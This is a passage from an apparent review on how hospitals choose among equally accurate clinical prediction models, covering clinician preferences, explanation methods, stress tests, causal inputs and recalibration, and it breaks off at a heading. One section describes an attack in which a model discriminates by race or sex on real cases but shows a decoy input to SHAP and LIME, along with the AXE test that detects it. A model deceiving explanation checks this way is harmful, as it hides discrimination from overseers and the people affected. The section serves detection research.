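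The overall result, reported in an appendix, is less encouraging. The clinicians chose the constrained model for 103 of the 216 patients (47.7%, 95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%). They had no clear preference, and the interval excludes a strong one for the constrained model. Their average confidence was 2.62 when they chose the constrained model and 2.65 when they chose the other model.

These two results are hard to reconcile. If clinicians recognised the constrained model when the plots differed a lot and guessed when they were similar, they should have chosen it more than half the time overall. If the chance of choosing the constrained model was 48% at the average distance of about 5.1, the coefficient implies about 62% at a distance of 7.1 and 34% at 3.1. The fact that larger differences are easier to detect cannot explain why clinicians would choose the *unconstrained* model two-thirds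 of the time when the plots were similar. Chance might explain it, as the evidence for the slope is only moderately strong. The regression also had no term for individual clinicians, although each made 36 of the choices.

No two clinicians saw the same patient, so the study can't show whether they would have agreed with each other. The nine pairs came from the extreme end of the range, and the paper does not give their accuracy, so the two models in a pair may not have been equally good. The registry records whether each of the 216 men survived, but the paper does not report whether the model a clinician chose had made the better prediction. Nobody used any of the models to treat a patient.

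For a hospital, the survey seems to have been more useful than the plots. The survey produced nine clear rules that a program could enforce without measurably lowering AUC, but clinicians who judged individual predictions did not prefer the model that obeyed those rules. The five people surveyed and the six in the experiment may not have been the same, but asking clinicians for rules is probably safer than inferring their expectations from their choices between plots.

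### Whether explanations identify the model

A clinician who rejects a SHAP plot may be objecting to the explanation method rather than the model. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) used four methods to explain a neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. SHAP counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions for slightly altered copies of the patient's data, counted it as evidence for diabetes. A third method gave most weight to an input for family history. A clinician could reasonably accept one of these explanations and reject another, although the network was the same.

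A developer can also exploit SHAP and LIME, because both examine artificial cases that combine characteristics in ways real people may not. Rawal and colleagues repeated a known attack in which a model uses race or sex for realistic cases but switches to a harmless decoy input for artificial ones. The explanation then attributes the predictions to the decoy, even though the model discriminates against real people.

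To detect this, they use a test called AXE, which scores an explanation by how well the inputs it names can reproduce the model's predictions:

1. For each person, AXE takes the input or inputs that the explanation ranks highest.
2. It finds the people in the dataset who are most similar on those inputs alone.
3. It guesses the model's prediction for this person from the model's predictions for those neighbours.
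4. The score is the share of people for whom the guess is right.

In ten tests on credit and criminal-justice data, AXE always scored the true explanation above the decoys. For one model built to fool SHAP on the COMPAS data, the explanation that named race scored 0.968 and the one that named the decoy scored 0.761. Of two older measures, which change an input and measure how much the prediction changes, one failed in three of the ten tests and the other in seven.

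AXE would be less useful for the objections clinicians raise. It ignores the direction of an effect, so an explanation in which asthma raises the risk of death would score the same as one in which asthma lowers it. It also considers only cases like those in the dataset. Rawal and colleagues intend this because they think models that work the same way on real cases should get the same explanation. But AXE could not distinguish the two models in the earlier intensive-care example, because every past patient had both the lung disease and the treatment or neither. For either model, an explanation that named the disease would score the same as one that named the treatment.

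A hospital can find out which of the two inputs each model uses by running both on an invented patient who has the disease but is on an ordinary ward. Clinicians can see this directly in short trees and GAMs. Explanations are easy to mistake for medical facts. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) points out that explanations can vary widely across a Rashomon set, so a SHAP plot shows how one model uses PSA, not how PSA affects patients.

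### Models that people can read

An older experiment suggests that experts prefer constrained models when they can read them. In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001) used a program that learns if-then rules from two datasets, one for dementia screening and one for the risk of intellectual disability. They ran it with and without monotonicity constraints, then showed the rules to experts and asked how willing they would be to use them in practice.

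The rules learned with constraints were at least as accurate as the others, and the experts were, on average, more willing to use them. This result may be clearer than the one for prostate cancer because of the format in which experts saw the models. They would immediately notice a rule that treated a wrong answer on a memory test as evidence against dementia, but a SHAP plot for one patient might never reveal such a flaw. However, the experts only said they were willing to use the rules, and they might have stopped using them after seeing them make mistakes. Laboratory studies of algorithm aversion address that possibility.

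Experts may also reject rules that only approximate a model. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, researchers showed physicians several ways to explain a system that recommends ventilator settings. The physicians unanimously opposed the rule-based explanation. They feared it would make the system look simpler than it was, give users a false sense of security, and teach inexperienced staff relationships that nobody had validated. Pazzani and colleagues' rules did not have this problem because they were the model itself.

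People may also differ in which readable model they prefer. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, tested this with 108 people who had management experience but were not clinicians. The participants played managers of a bike-sharing company and used GAMs that predicted demand. The researchers had trained 92 versions, each explaining at least 83% of the variation in demand. They differed in which inputs they used, how detailed their curves were, how many input pairs they combined, and whether the curves for temperature and wind speed had to be monotonic.

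Fifty-three participants rated how helpful they found a series of GAMs, while an algorithm gradually favoured the features that each person rated well. The other 55 got a version at random. Everyone then wrote five business insights based on their final model, and the researchers scored the insights from 0 to 6. The average was 1.82 with personalised models and 1.88 with random ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants' own ratings of their final models did not differ significantly either.

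The 53 participants with personalised models ended up with 44 different versions, which the paper presents as evidence that people want different things. But giving each participant one of the 92 versions at random would have produced about 40 different ones on average. Participants' ratings are somewhat better evidence, because many people consistently liked or disliked a particular feature. They were sharply divided on making both temperature and wind speed monotonic, and almost all disliked making only wind speed monotonic. People without a professional reason to expect a monotonic effect may see no benefit in the constraint. Overall, the study gives little reason to let each user of a prediction model have a personal version.

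### Whether preferred models are safer

The largest comparison of clinicians' preferences with their safety ratings involves language models that answer medical questions. *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues) analyses 18,685 choices by 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. The clinicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which of 13 models had written them. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, and a score of −1 or below meant a clinically meaningful failure. Some models that clinicians often preferred still had many failures.

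A fuller analysis by the same group, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), has 26,804 choices. It gives each model a preference score s, such that

P(clinician prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The table shows seven of the models, all of which date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Preference score | Failures on harmlessness | Failures on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
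| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The formula predicts that clinicians would prefer GPT-OSS to DeepSeek-Chat about 60% of the time, even though GPT-OSS had more than three times as many failures in its harmlessness ratings. Across the 12 models in the paper's table, the correlation between preference score and harmlessness failure rate is about −0.06, practically zero. (A figure in the paper gives −0.61, which does not match the table.) But a model's failure rate depends partly on which questions it got, because the models did not all answer the same ones. Some had to interpret heart tracings, where 89.9% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy, while others received only text.

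A better test is whether clinicians who compared two answers to the same question chose the one they rated as safer. Elhassan and colleagues report this for about 5,160 comparisons. The preferred answer scored higher on harmlessness in 54.0% of them, the same in 42.0%, and lower in 4.0%. So when clinicians rated one answer as safer, they preferred it about 93% of the time. The equivalent figure for accuracy is about 97%. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise the 46.0% of comparisons, mostly ties, in which the preferred answer scored no higher on harmlessness, since these choices contain no evidence that it was safer.

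These percentages probably exaggerate how well preference tracks safety. The same person made the choice and gave the scores, and someone who likes an answer may score it generously on everything, including safety. Nobody measured what would have happened to a patient. Still, the results suggest that clinicians rarely choose an answer they consider more dangerous. Their preferences are less useful when they see no difference in safety, because they then choose for some other reason.

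The clinicians' choices could reflect presentation, since the preferred answers tended to be longer. A statistical model based on length, clarity and completeness predicted the choices slightly better than one based on harmlessness and accuracy, with scores of 0.588 and 0.551 on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing. Using all the features together raised the score only to 0.731, so the two groups of features overlap heavily. Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness surface features, but completeness is arguably substantive, because an answer that omits a warning sign can be dangerous.

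### From written answers to risk predictions

These findings apply only partly to the choice between risk models. A risk prediction is a number, so clinicians can't prefer it for being fluent or long. But its explanation, such as a tidy plot or a short tree with familiar inputs, could appeal to them for reasons unrelated to whether the model is right. The even split in the prostate cancer experiment also shows that clinicians do not necessarily prefer the model consistent with clinical rules.

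Individual risk predictions are also harder to judge than written answers. A doctor can recognise a wrong drug dose from medical knowledge, but cannot tell whether a particular patient's risk of death is 20% or 30%. Whether that patient lives or dies does not show which figure was right. Recorded outcomes for thousands of patients can show which model is more accurate, so hospitals have less need to measure accuracy by clinicians' preferences. They need clinicians mainly for what the records leave out, such as why asthmatics survived pneumonia.

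The language models in the table had very different failure rates, so picking the most popular one could be a serious mistake. Choosing by preference is less risky within a Rashomon set, where measured losses differ by at most ε. The most directly applicable finding is that a hospital should not treat clinicians' approval of a model as evidence of its safety, and should check for specific dangers separately.

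### How much experts disagree

Few of these studies measured how much experts disagreed about the same case. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, clinicians agreed moderately well about whether an answer was harmful but less well about whether it was accurate, so a single clinician's rating of accuracy is a poor standard for judging a model.

*Prototyping and evaluation of a clinical decision support system in long-term care* gives more exact figures for a system that suggests which care measures suit a nursing-home resident. Two experts rated each suggestion as correct or wrong, and gave the same rating 67% of the time. They agreed on 83% of the measures the system recommended, 61% of those it discouraged, and 34% of those it called unclear. Overall, they agreed only slightly more often than chance, since 72% of all ratings were "correct" and two raters answering at random in that proportion would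 agree about 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²). The sample was small, and the experts judged particular suggestions, not general rules.

Asking several experts helps if their mistakes are independent. Suppose five clinicians each have a 70% chance of being right about the direction of an effect. The majority will be right about 84% of the time if they err independently, but only 70% of the time if they all make the same mistakes. In the earlier break-even example, experts had to be right more than 70% of the time for following them to be worthwhile. The hospital should therefore follow the five independent clinicians, but would only break even by following the five who share their mistakes.

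## Tests on other hospitals, later years and altered data

Following clinicians' preferences can noticeably improve average accuracy only if the data change enough, because models that are nearly equally accurate on past patients stay nearly equal after a small enough shift. The useful tests are therefore the ones where something important changed, such as the hospital, the camera or the record system. These tests leave little doubt that models with equal scores can behave very differently on new data, but it is much less clear whether experts can tell in advance which models will do well.

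### Stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated underspecification with copies of a model that differed only in settings such as the random seed. Their *stress tests* measure behaviour that an ordinary test does not. A stress test can compare accuracy across groups of patients, use data from a new source, or change one detail of a case to see whether the prediction changes.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 to recognise everyday objects, then altered the test photographs. The standard deviation in the table measures how much the copies' accuracy varied.

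| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but on pixelated ones, one copy might identify 15% of the objects and another 24%. Scores on ordinary photographs were little help in predicting which copies would do better on the stress tests, because the correlations were weak and could have been zero.

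A similar test used ten copies of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. Their AUCs varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test (p = 0.007), even allowing for the smaller number of images (287 compared with 3,712). Two copies had almost identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. The evidence from a network that classifies skin conditions is weaker. Its copies' accuracy seemed to vary more within some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could explain this for three of the four types tested (p = 0.03 for the fourth).

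Clinicians' knowledge has a clearer role in the experiment on acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors diagnose from creatinine in the blood. The experiment used data from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Fifteen networks (three types, with five random seeds each) predicted every six hours whether a patient would develop the condition within 48 hours. They all scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale that measures how well a model finds rare cases.

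Hospitals usually measure creatinine in the morning, along with other routine tests, and repeat it at other times for patients who need closer monitoring. The time of a test therefore partly reflects how worried doctors are and the ward's routine, which may differ at other hospitals. D'Amour and colleagues shifted each patient's records by a fixed number of hours, then also removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The networks' scores fell and spread further apart. The changes affected two networks that differed only in their random seed to very different degrees, and the decisions that changed in one network were mostly for different patients or times than those that changed in the other.

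A doctor who thinks the time of day should not affect the prediction could use this test to choose among the 15 networks. Following this preference may not reduce accuracy on past data, because in a preliminary experiment a network trained without the time of day scored just as well on the ordinary test. However, the doctor's belief is only approximately true, since kidney function varies over the day. Shifting the records is also an artificial change, and a network that does well on shifted records could still fail at another hospital.

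A model that passes one stress test may fail another. In a separate experiment with 100 language models and 12 stress tests, results on most pairs of tests were only weakly correlated. A hospital therefore needs a test for each change it expects, and its staff are more likely than the developers to know that a new scanner is coming. Averaging the models doesn't remove the need for these tests. *Revisiting Rashomon* notes that when models vary a lot on a stress test, their average can do worse than the best of them.

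These experiments show that choosing well among equally accurate models has benefits. They do not test whether experts can make that choice, and a clinician can judge a random seed only by how the resulting model behaves.

### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

A strong artifact can mislead every copy of a model, even when the copies differ by chance. Zech and colleagues (2018) and DeGrave and colleagues (2021) describe chest X-ray models that learned hospital markers or other shortcuts instead of signs of disease.

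A model can score well on a test by using such a shortcut. Suppose a developer pools 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals. Hospital A admits sicker patients, and 300 of its X-rays come from patients with pneumonia, compared with 20 at hospital B. The model uses only the hospital's label in the corner of each image, and gives every patient from A a higher risk.

The model's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. It ranks the two correctly when the patient with pneumonia comes from A and the other comes from B. Hospital A has 300 of the 320 patients with pneumonia, and B has 980 of the 1,680 without it, so this probability is (300/320) × (980/1,680) = 0.547. The two patients come from the same hospital, and so have the same predicted risk, with probability 0.427. The AUC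 is therefore 0.547 + 0.427/2 = 0.76. Within either hospital it is 0.5, no better than guessing.

A model that combines the label with real signs of pneumonia would score higher still on the pooled data. A sound model that uses only the lungs could then fall outside the Rashomon set, as in the ink-mark example. Measuring the AUC separately within each hospital removes this advantage, because all images from the same hospital have the same label. This check only requires knowing which hospital each image came from, so it should come before any expert review.

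### Record codes with the same meaning

The most direct evidence in favour of expert knowledge comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, which changed its record system in 2008. MIMIC-III, a public research database, covers the hospital's patients from 2001 to 2012. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and Boag (2019) tested how well models trained on earlier years predicted later ones. According to Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), the AUC for predicting deaths dropped suddenly when the system changed. Most researchers could not have noticed the drop, because the public database hides the real dates to protect patients' privacy, so their training and test sets mix different years.

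As an example of what went wrong, *Rethinking clinical prediction*, a 2018 paper on the same problem, lists four codes for white blood cell count, three from the old system and one from the new. A model that treats each code as a separate input learns from the old records how the first three relate to death, but it learns nothing about the fourth, which never appears in those records. After the change, the three inputs it relies on are empty, and it cannot use the one that replaced them.

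Nestor and colleagues addressed this by grouping the codes into expert-defined clinical concepts, so that all four codes feed one input. With this grouping, the AUC fell by only 0.06 for predicting deaths and 0.03 for predicting length of stay. The grouping also worked better than automatic ways of making the inputs robust. A fall of 0.06 is still substantial, since it is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the seven credit models described earlier.

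The experts' knowledge helped because records from before 2008, however many, could not show what the new code would mean. In the terms of the break-even rule, the old pattern was certain to fail and the experts were almost certain to be right. But anyone can check what a code means, whereas a medical belief, such as that some disease raises the risk of death, may be wrong. The experts also chose the inputs to new models rather than choosing among finished models that were equally accurate. The result therefore supports asking experts what the data mean more than it supports asking which model they prefer.

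Models still needed retraining when experts had grouped their inputs. *Rethinking clinical prediction* found that models matched the performance reported for data from mixed years only when they used the grouped inputs and researchers kept retraining them.

Another 2018 paper, *Measuring the Stability of EHR- and EKG-based Predictive Models*, compared two kinds of input for predicting the result of a troponin test, a blood test that doctors use to confirm a heart attack. Predictors based on electrical tracings of the heart were more stable than those based on past diagnoses and medications across two groups of patients who differed in how often they used health care. A cardiologist might well have expected this, since a diagnosis appears in the records only if the patient saw a doctor.

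### Restricting models to causes

A model that uses only what experts know to be causes of an outcome might work better in a new hospital, because a cause should still predict the outcome there, while a mere correlation may not. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this idea on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on some groups of people and tested them on others, such as people of a different race in the diabetes task.

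Nastl and Hardt used published research and a medical practitioner's advice to classify the inputs. *Causal* inputs almost certainly affect the outcome and are hard to see as consequences of it. *Arguably causal* inputs include these and others that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. For diabetes, the causal inputs were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can cause weight gain. The table gives the number of inputs for five of the medical tasks.

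| Task | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models of many types for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, models that used every input were the most accurate, within the margin of error, on both the familiar groups and the new ones. They also compared the models by *shift gap*, the difference between a model's accuracy on the new groups and on the familiar ones. Models that used every input had a significantly smaller gap than causal models in seven tasks. The causal models had the smaller gap only for death in hospital, because they predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

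Five tasks had inputs that are probably consequences of the outcome. Adding them to the arguably causal inputs improved accuracy on the new groups in all five. Models trained with methods designed to find causal relationships did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs.

This is strong evidence against using only the inputs that experts are sure are causes, but clinicians who object to a model rarely ask for such a severe restriction. Five inputs out of 7,491 leave a model with very little information, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models mostly predicted the more common outcome. The arguably causal inputs are closer to what a cautious expert might choose, and in 15 tasks models that used them had about the same shift gap as models with every input. So the experts' selection gave no visible protection, but it did not make the models more fragile.

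The study's comparison also differs from a choice within a Rashomon set, because the causal models were often clearly less accurate on familiar groups. The study found that expert knowledge did not justify a large loss of accuracy on past data, but it did not test whether experts can choose well between two models with the same historical accuracy.

Nastl and Hardt tested 500 random subsets of the inputs for each task to see whether another selection would work better. Only a few subsets, all in one education task, did significantly better than the full set of inputs. The search covered only a tiny share of the possible subsets (even the 25 diabetes inputs have about 34 million), so a better selection may exist.

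The exception was predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly in ASSISTments, an online tutoring system. Accuracy on new groups improved when the model was not given the skill that the question tested. Yet the skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, because some skills are harder than others. Nastl and Hardt don't explain this result. Perhaps a skill that is hard for students at one school is easier at another, where teachers cover it better.

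### Why a true causal belief can cost accuracy

A belief about causes can be correct and still lead to a worse model, because the consequences of a disease are often better evidence of it than its causes. Suppose a hospital wants to detect a disease using either a risk factor or a complication. These figures are invented:

- The disease affects 35% of people with the risk factor and 15% of people without it.
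- The complication occurs in 60% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it.

The share of people with the risk factor rises from a quarter in the old population to three-quarters in the new one, so the share with the disease rises from 20% to 30%. Nothing else changes, including the causal relationship between the risk factor and the disease.

A model that uses only the risk factor never estimates a risk above 50%, so its most accurate prediction is that nobody has the disease. The other model predicts disease in everyone who has the complication.

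| Model | Accuracy in the old population | Accuracy in the new population | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factor only | 80.0% | 70.0% | −10.0 points |
| Complication only | 88.0% | 84.5% | −3.5 points |

The causal model is less accurate in both populations, and its accuracy also falls more in the new one. But it could still give correct probabilities there, of 35% and 15%. Nastl and Hardt scored models by accuracy and balanced accuracy, which don't measure whether probabilities are correct. A hospital that needs calibrated risks might therefore find a causal model more useful than their results suggest.

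A causal effect can also change from place to place. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes may have improved teaching in Tennessee but helped much less in California. The size of a medical effect can likewise depend on what treatment is available. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), a reply to their study, argues that several of the causal inputs in their data had a different relationship with the outcome in the new groups, while some non-causal inputs had a stable one. It criticises Nastl and Hardt for not checking stability before they chose the inputs.

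This criticism explains the result but gives little support to the original idea. A hospital needs records from several places or periods to check whether a relationship is stable. If it has them, it can select inputs directly for stability, and it matters less whether experts consider an input a cause.

The theoretical case for causal models is also narrower than it sounds. It assumes that the data include every direct cause of the outcome, and that other variables may change by any amount while the causal mechanism stays the same. Under these assumptions, the causal model f_c satisfies

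expected loss of f_c on new data ≤ min over f of [ max over Q of the expected loss of f on Q ]

where Q ranges over all the populations that such changes could produce. The right-hand side is the lowest worst-case loss any model can achieve. The guarantee therefore protects a hospital against extreme changes but does not promise the lowest loss after a moderate one. Suppose a causal model's loss is always 0.20, while a model with every input has a loss of 0.16 after a moderate shift and 0.35 after an extreme one. The causal model has the lower expected loss only if the chance of an extreme shift exceeds 21% (0.04/0.19). In Nastl and Hardt's simulations too, causal inputs came out ahead only after a strong shift.

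Many real changes may favour using every input. If two hospitals differ only in how common each type of patient is, the most accurate prediction for each type is the same in both. A model that has learned these predictions at one hospital is therefore also the most accurate at the other, whether or not its inputs cause the outcome.

Nastl and Hardt name two medical problems in which causal methods may still help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting deaths in hospital across a change of record system. In both cases, something that shaped the old records disappears, intensive treatment in the first and the old codes in the second. Expert knowledge seems most useful when the experts can identify which influence on the records will disappear.

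### Selecting models with random noise

A hospital can also try to select a robust model without asking anyone's opinion. Zhang, Tran and Weng (2025), in *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework*, do this by altering the data on which they compare the models:

1. They take the held-out patients and add small random changes, shifting numbers slightly and occasionally switching a category. The recorded outcomes stay the same.
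2. They repeat this to create many altered versions of the data.
3. They score every model on every version, without retraining any of them.
4. They summarise each model's scores by a cautious figure, such as the 25th percentile, and pick the model with the highest one.

Suppose model A scores 0.82 on the original data and model B scores 0.81. On five altered versions, A scores 0.80, 0.79, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.72, while B scores 0.81, 0.80, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.79. The 25th percentile is 0.74 for A and 0.79 for B, so the method picks B, although the usual comparison would have picked A.

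Zhang and colleagues score models partly by *intervention efficiency*, which suits hospitals that can act on only some of their patients. It is the number of true cases the hospital finds with the model, divided by the number it would find by choosing patients at random. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will become ill and the hospital can follow up 100. It would find 10 true cases on average by choosing at random, so if it finds 40 with the model, the efficiency is 4.

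The method was tested on two cancer datasets. The table shows how often it picked a better model than an ordinary comparison did. The F1 score combines the share of flagged patients who are true cases with the share of true cases that the model flags.

| Data and measure | New method better | Ordinary method better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer, efficiency when following up 10% | 60.0% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
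| Cervical cancer, F1 score | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Breast cancer, efficiency when following up 10% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 28.0% |
| Breast cancer, efficiency when following up 50–90% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| Breast cancer, F1 score | 52.0% | 16.0% | 32.0% |

These figures are probably too favourable, because they come from whichever amount of noise gave the new method its largest lead. That amount varied widely, and for cervical cancer and the F1 score it was a standard deviation of one millionth, which barely tests robustness. The percentages in the first row are consistent with 18 wins, 8 losses and 4 ties. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time, even if the repetitions were independent and nobody had tuned the noise.

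The method also tests only one kind of change. Random noise resembles measurement error, so the method can expose a model that depends on tiny differences in a blood test. But a model that treats asthma as protective would look stable, because most of the altered records would still list asthma correctly and all of them would keep the same outcomes. Clinicians still have to object to such a pattern. They could also help set the amount of noise, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Clinicians can estimate from experience, or measure, how much a patient's blood pressure varies between two readings.

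### Matching a model to a hospital

A hospital that has no usable model of its own may have to choose among models from elsewhere. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, propose choosing the model whose original patients had an average outcome closest to that of the hospital's own patients. The hospital does not need individual patient records from the other hospitals.

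They tested the rule on patients from six centres in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. The models predicted whether the cancer would return within five years. The table covers patients who had surgery without chemotherapy, for whom five of the centres had data. A distance is the difference between two centres' average five-year survival without recurrence.

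| Model trained at | Patients | Survival without recurrence | Distance from Johns Hopkins | Distance from Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | 157 | 21.6% | – | 32.8 points |
| Yokohama | 117 | 24.4% | 2.8 points | 30.0 points |
| Rotterdam | 1,058 | 24.6% | 3.0 points | 29.8 points |
| Cleveland | 225 | 54.4% | 32.8 points | – |
| Graz | 165 | 61.6% | 40.0 points | 7.2 points |

For Cleveland, the rule picks the Austrian model, which proved more useful there than the other three. A surgeon in Cleveland might reasonably expect a model from another American hospital to suit local patients best.

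Bertsimas and colleagues measured calibration by the average gap between predicted and observed risk. Across all pairs of centres, calibration tended to be worse when the distance was greater, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy. The Johns Hopkins model's average gap was below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama but almost 0.35 in Graz. Researchers who had tested the model only in those first two cities would have concluded that it works well elsewhere.

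Much of this correlation follows from arithmetic. About 78% of the Johns Hopkins patients had a recurrence or died within five years, compared with 38% in Graz. A model that has learned the Johns Hopkins rate will overestimate risk in Graz by roughly 40 points on average, even if it ranks patients there perfectly. The rule therefore mainly selects the model that needs the least recalibration. Bertsimas and colleagues recommend the rule when a hospital cannot recalibrate, but a hospital that knows its average outcome could already adjust a model's intercept until the average prediction matches.

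The rule can also favour a model from a small study over one from a large study because of a trivial difference in distance. For Johns Hopkins, it picks Yokohama's model, although Rotterdam's had nine times as many patients and was slightly better calibrated at Johns Hopkins. A well-calibrated model can also be of little use. In Cleveland, the Graz model's predictions lay mostly between 20% and 45%, so it barely separated patients with different prospects. Using it to decide who should get chemotherapy was hardly better than treating everyone. Bertsimas and colleagues trained all the candidate models themselves, with the same inputs. Published models differ in their inputs and methods, so the rule may work less well for them.

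The same researchers tried to make models work better at other hospitals before deployment by giving some training patients more weight. They divided patients into eight groups by predicted risk and weighted each group to match the results of a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier ones. If a group made up 10% of the training patients but 20% of the wider population, each patient in it counted twice. The weighting improved average calibration at other centres for three of the five surgery-only training groups and four of the five with chemotherapy. Like recalibration, it had little effect on how well the models ranked patients.

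### A direct test of expert choice

None of these studies let clinicians pick one model from a Rashomon set and then compared it, at another hospital, with the model that performed best on past data. Vallon and colleagues had suitable models for this comparison, with and without their prostate cancer constraints, but did not test them on data from outside the original registry.

A direct test would start with a Rashomon set built from one hospital's records. Clinicians would state their rules or choose a model before anyone looked at data from other hospitals. At each new hospital, the researchers would then score the clinicians' choice, the model that did best on the original records, and the average of models drawn at random from the set. The random models matter because the best model's lead on the original records may be luck. If the clinicians' choice beats that model but does no better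 than the random average, their knowledge did not improve the selection.

Such a test would need many hospitals, because patients at one hospital share the same scanners, codes and habits of care. With only five hospitals, the clinicians' choice would beat the history-best model at four or more 19% of the time even if each comparison were a coin toss. The researchers should also record what changed at each hospital. Clinicians who object to a pattern caused by intensive treatment are predicting that it won't hold at hospitals that treat patients differently. A new hospital with the same treatment policy can't test that prediction.

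## Studies of recalibrating and refitting on past records

No study has directly tested expert choice, but many have measured what happens when an organisation updates its model on newer records. These studies are the strongest evidence for the data-driven option. In simple cases, an organisation can use the next year's outcomes to check whether an update worked.

### Four kinds of update

Updates form a ladder, from changing one number to re-estimating the whole model.

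| Update | What the analyst estimates | Effect on the ranking of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | One number, which moves all predictions up or down | None |
| Intercept and slope | Two numbers; the slope spreads predictions out or pulls them together | None |
| Isotonic regression | A rising step curve from old predictions to new ones | Can create ties but not reversals |
| Full refit | Every coefficient in the model | Can change it completely |

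The first two rows use the recalibration formula given earlier, with the slope fixed at 1 in the first row. Isotonic regression finds the curve that best fits the outcomes without falling as predicted risk rises. Suppose an analyst sorts patients into four equal groups, from lowest to highest predicted risk, and the observed event rates are 2%, 6%, 4% and 12%. Because the rate falls from 6% to 4%, the method merges those two groups and gives both 5%. It can correct a model that is right about low-risk patients but overestimates risk for the others. If clinicians think the model ranks two groups in the wrong order, the method can't reverse them, although it may give both the same risk.

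Fitting a recalibration curve with many steps takes more outcomes than fitting a formula with two numbers, and a full refit usually needs the most data. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two numbers, because its sepsis and delirium datasets were small. *Learning from drops* (2026) recommends recalibrating when a model still ranks patients well but its probabilities are systematically wrong, and re-estimating the predictors' effects when their relationship with the outcome has changed substantially.

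### When only the event rate changes

Suppose a hospital's event rate falls from 10% to 5%. Patients who have the event still resemble those who had it before, and so do patients who don't. By Bayes' rule,

odds for one patient = overall odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more common the patient's characteristics are among people with the event than among people without it. This hasn't changed, so every patient's log-odds move by the same amount as the overall log-odds:

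ln(0.05/0.95) − ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.944 + 2.197 = −0.747

A patient with an old prediction of 30% had log-odds of −0.847. The new value is −1.594, a risk of about 17%. If the hospital treats everyone above 20%, the old model would lead it to unnecessarily treat this patient and everyone else whose old prediction was between 20% and about 35%.

The hospital can estimate the shift from a modest number of recent patients. With 500 patients and 25 events, the 95% confidence interval for the shift is roughly −1.15 to −0.35, which puts this patient's risk between 12% and 23%. If a better treatment lowered everyone's odds by the same factor and the mix of patients stayed the same, the required shift would be slightly larger than 0.747. The analyst would still need to estimate only one number, using the same method.

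Choosing a different model with the clinicians' help would add nothing here, because an expert-aligned model trained on the same records also assumes the old 10% rate and needs the same correction. The ranking hasn't become worse, because the AUC depends only on how predictions are distributed within the groups of patients with and without the event.

*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated changes in the event rate. Without updates, the model ranked patients as well as before and its calibration slope stayed within 0.02 of 1, but its intercept drifted further from zero at each check. When the event rate was constant, updating the model gave worse calibration than leaving it alone, presumably because each update fitted some noise.

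### Calibration drift in hospitals

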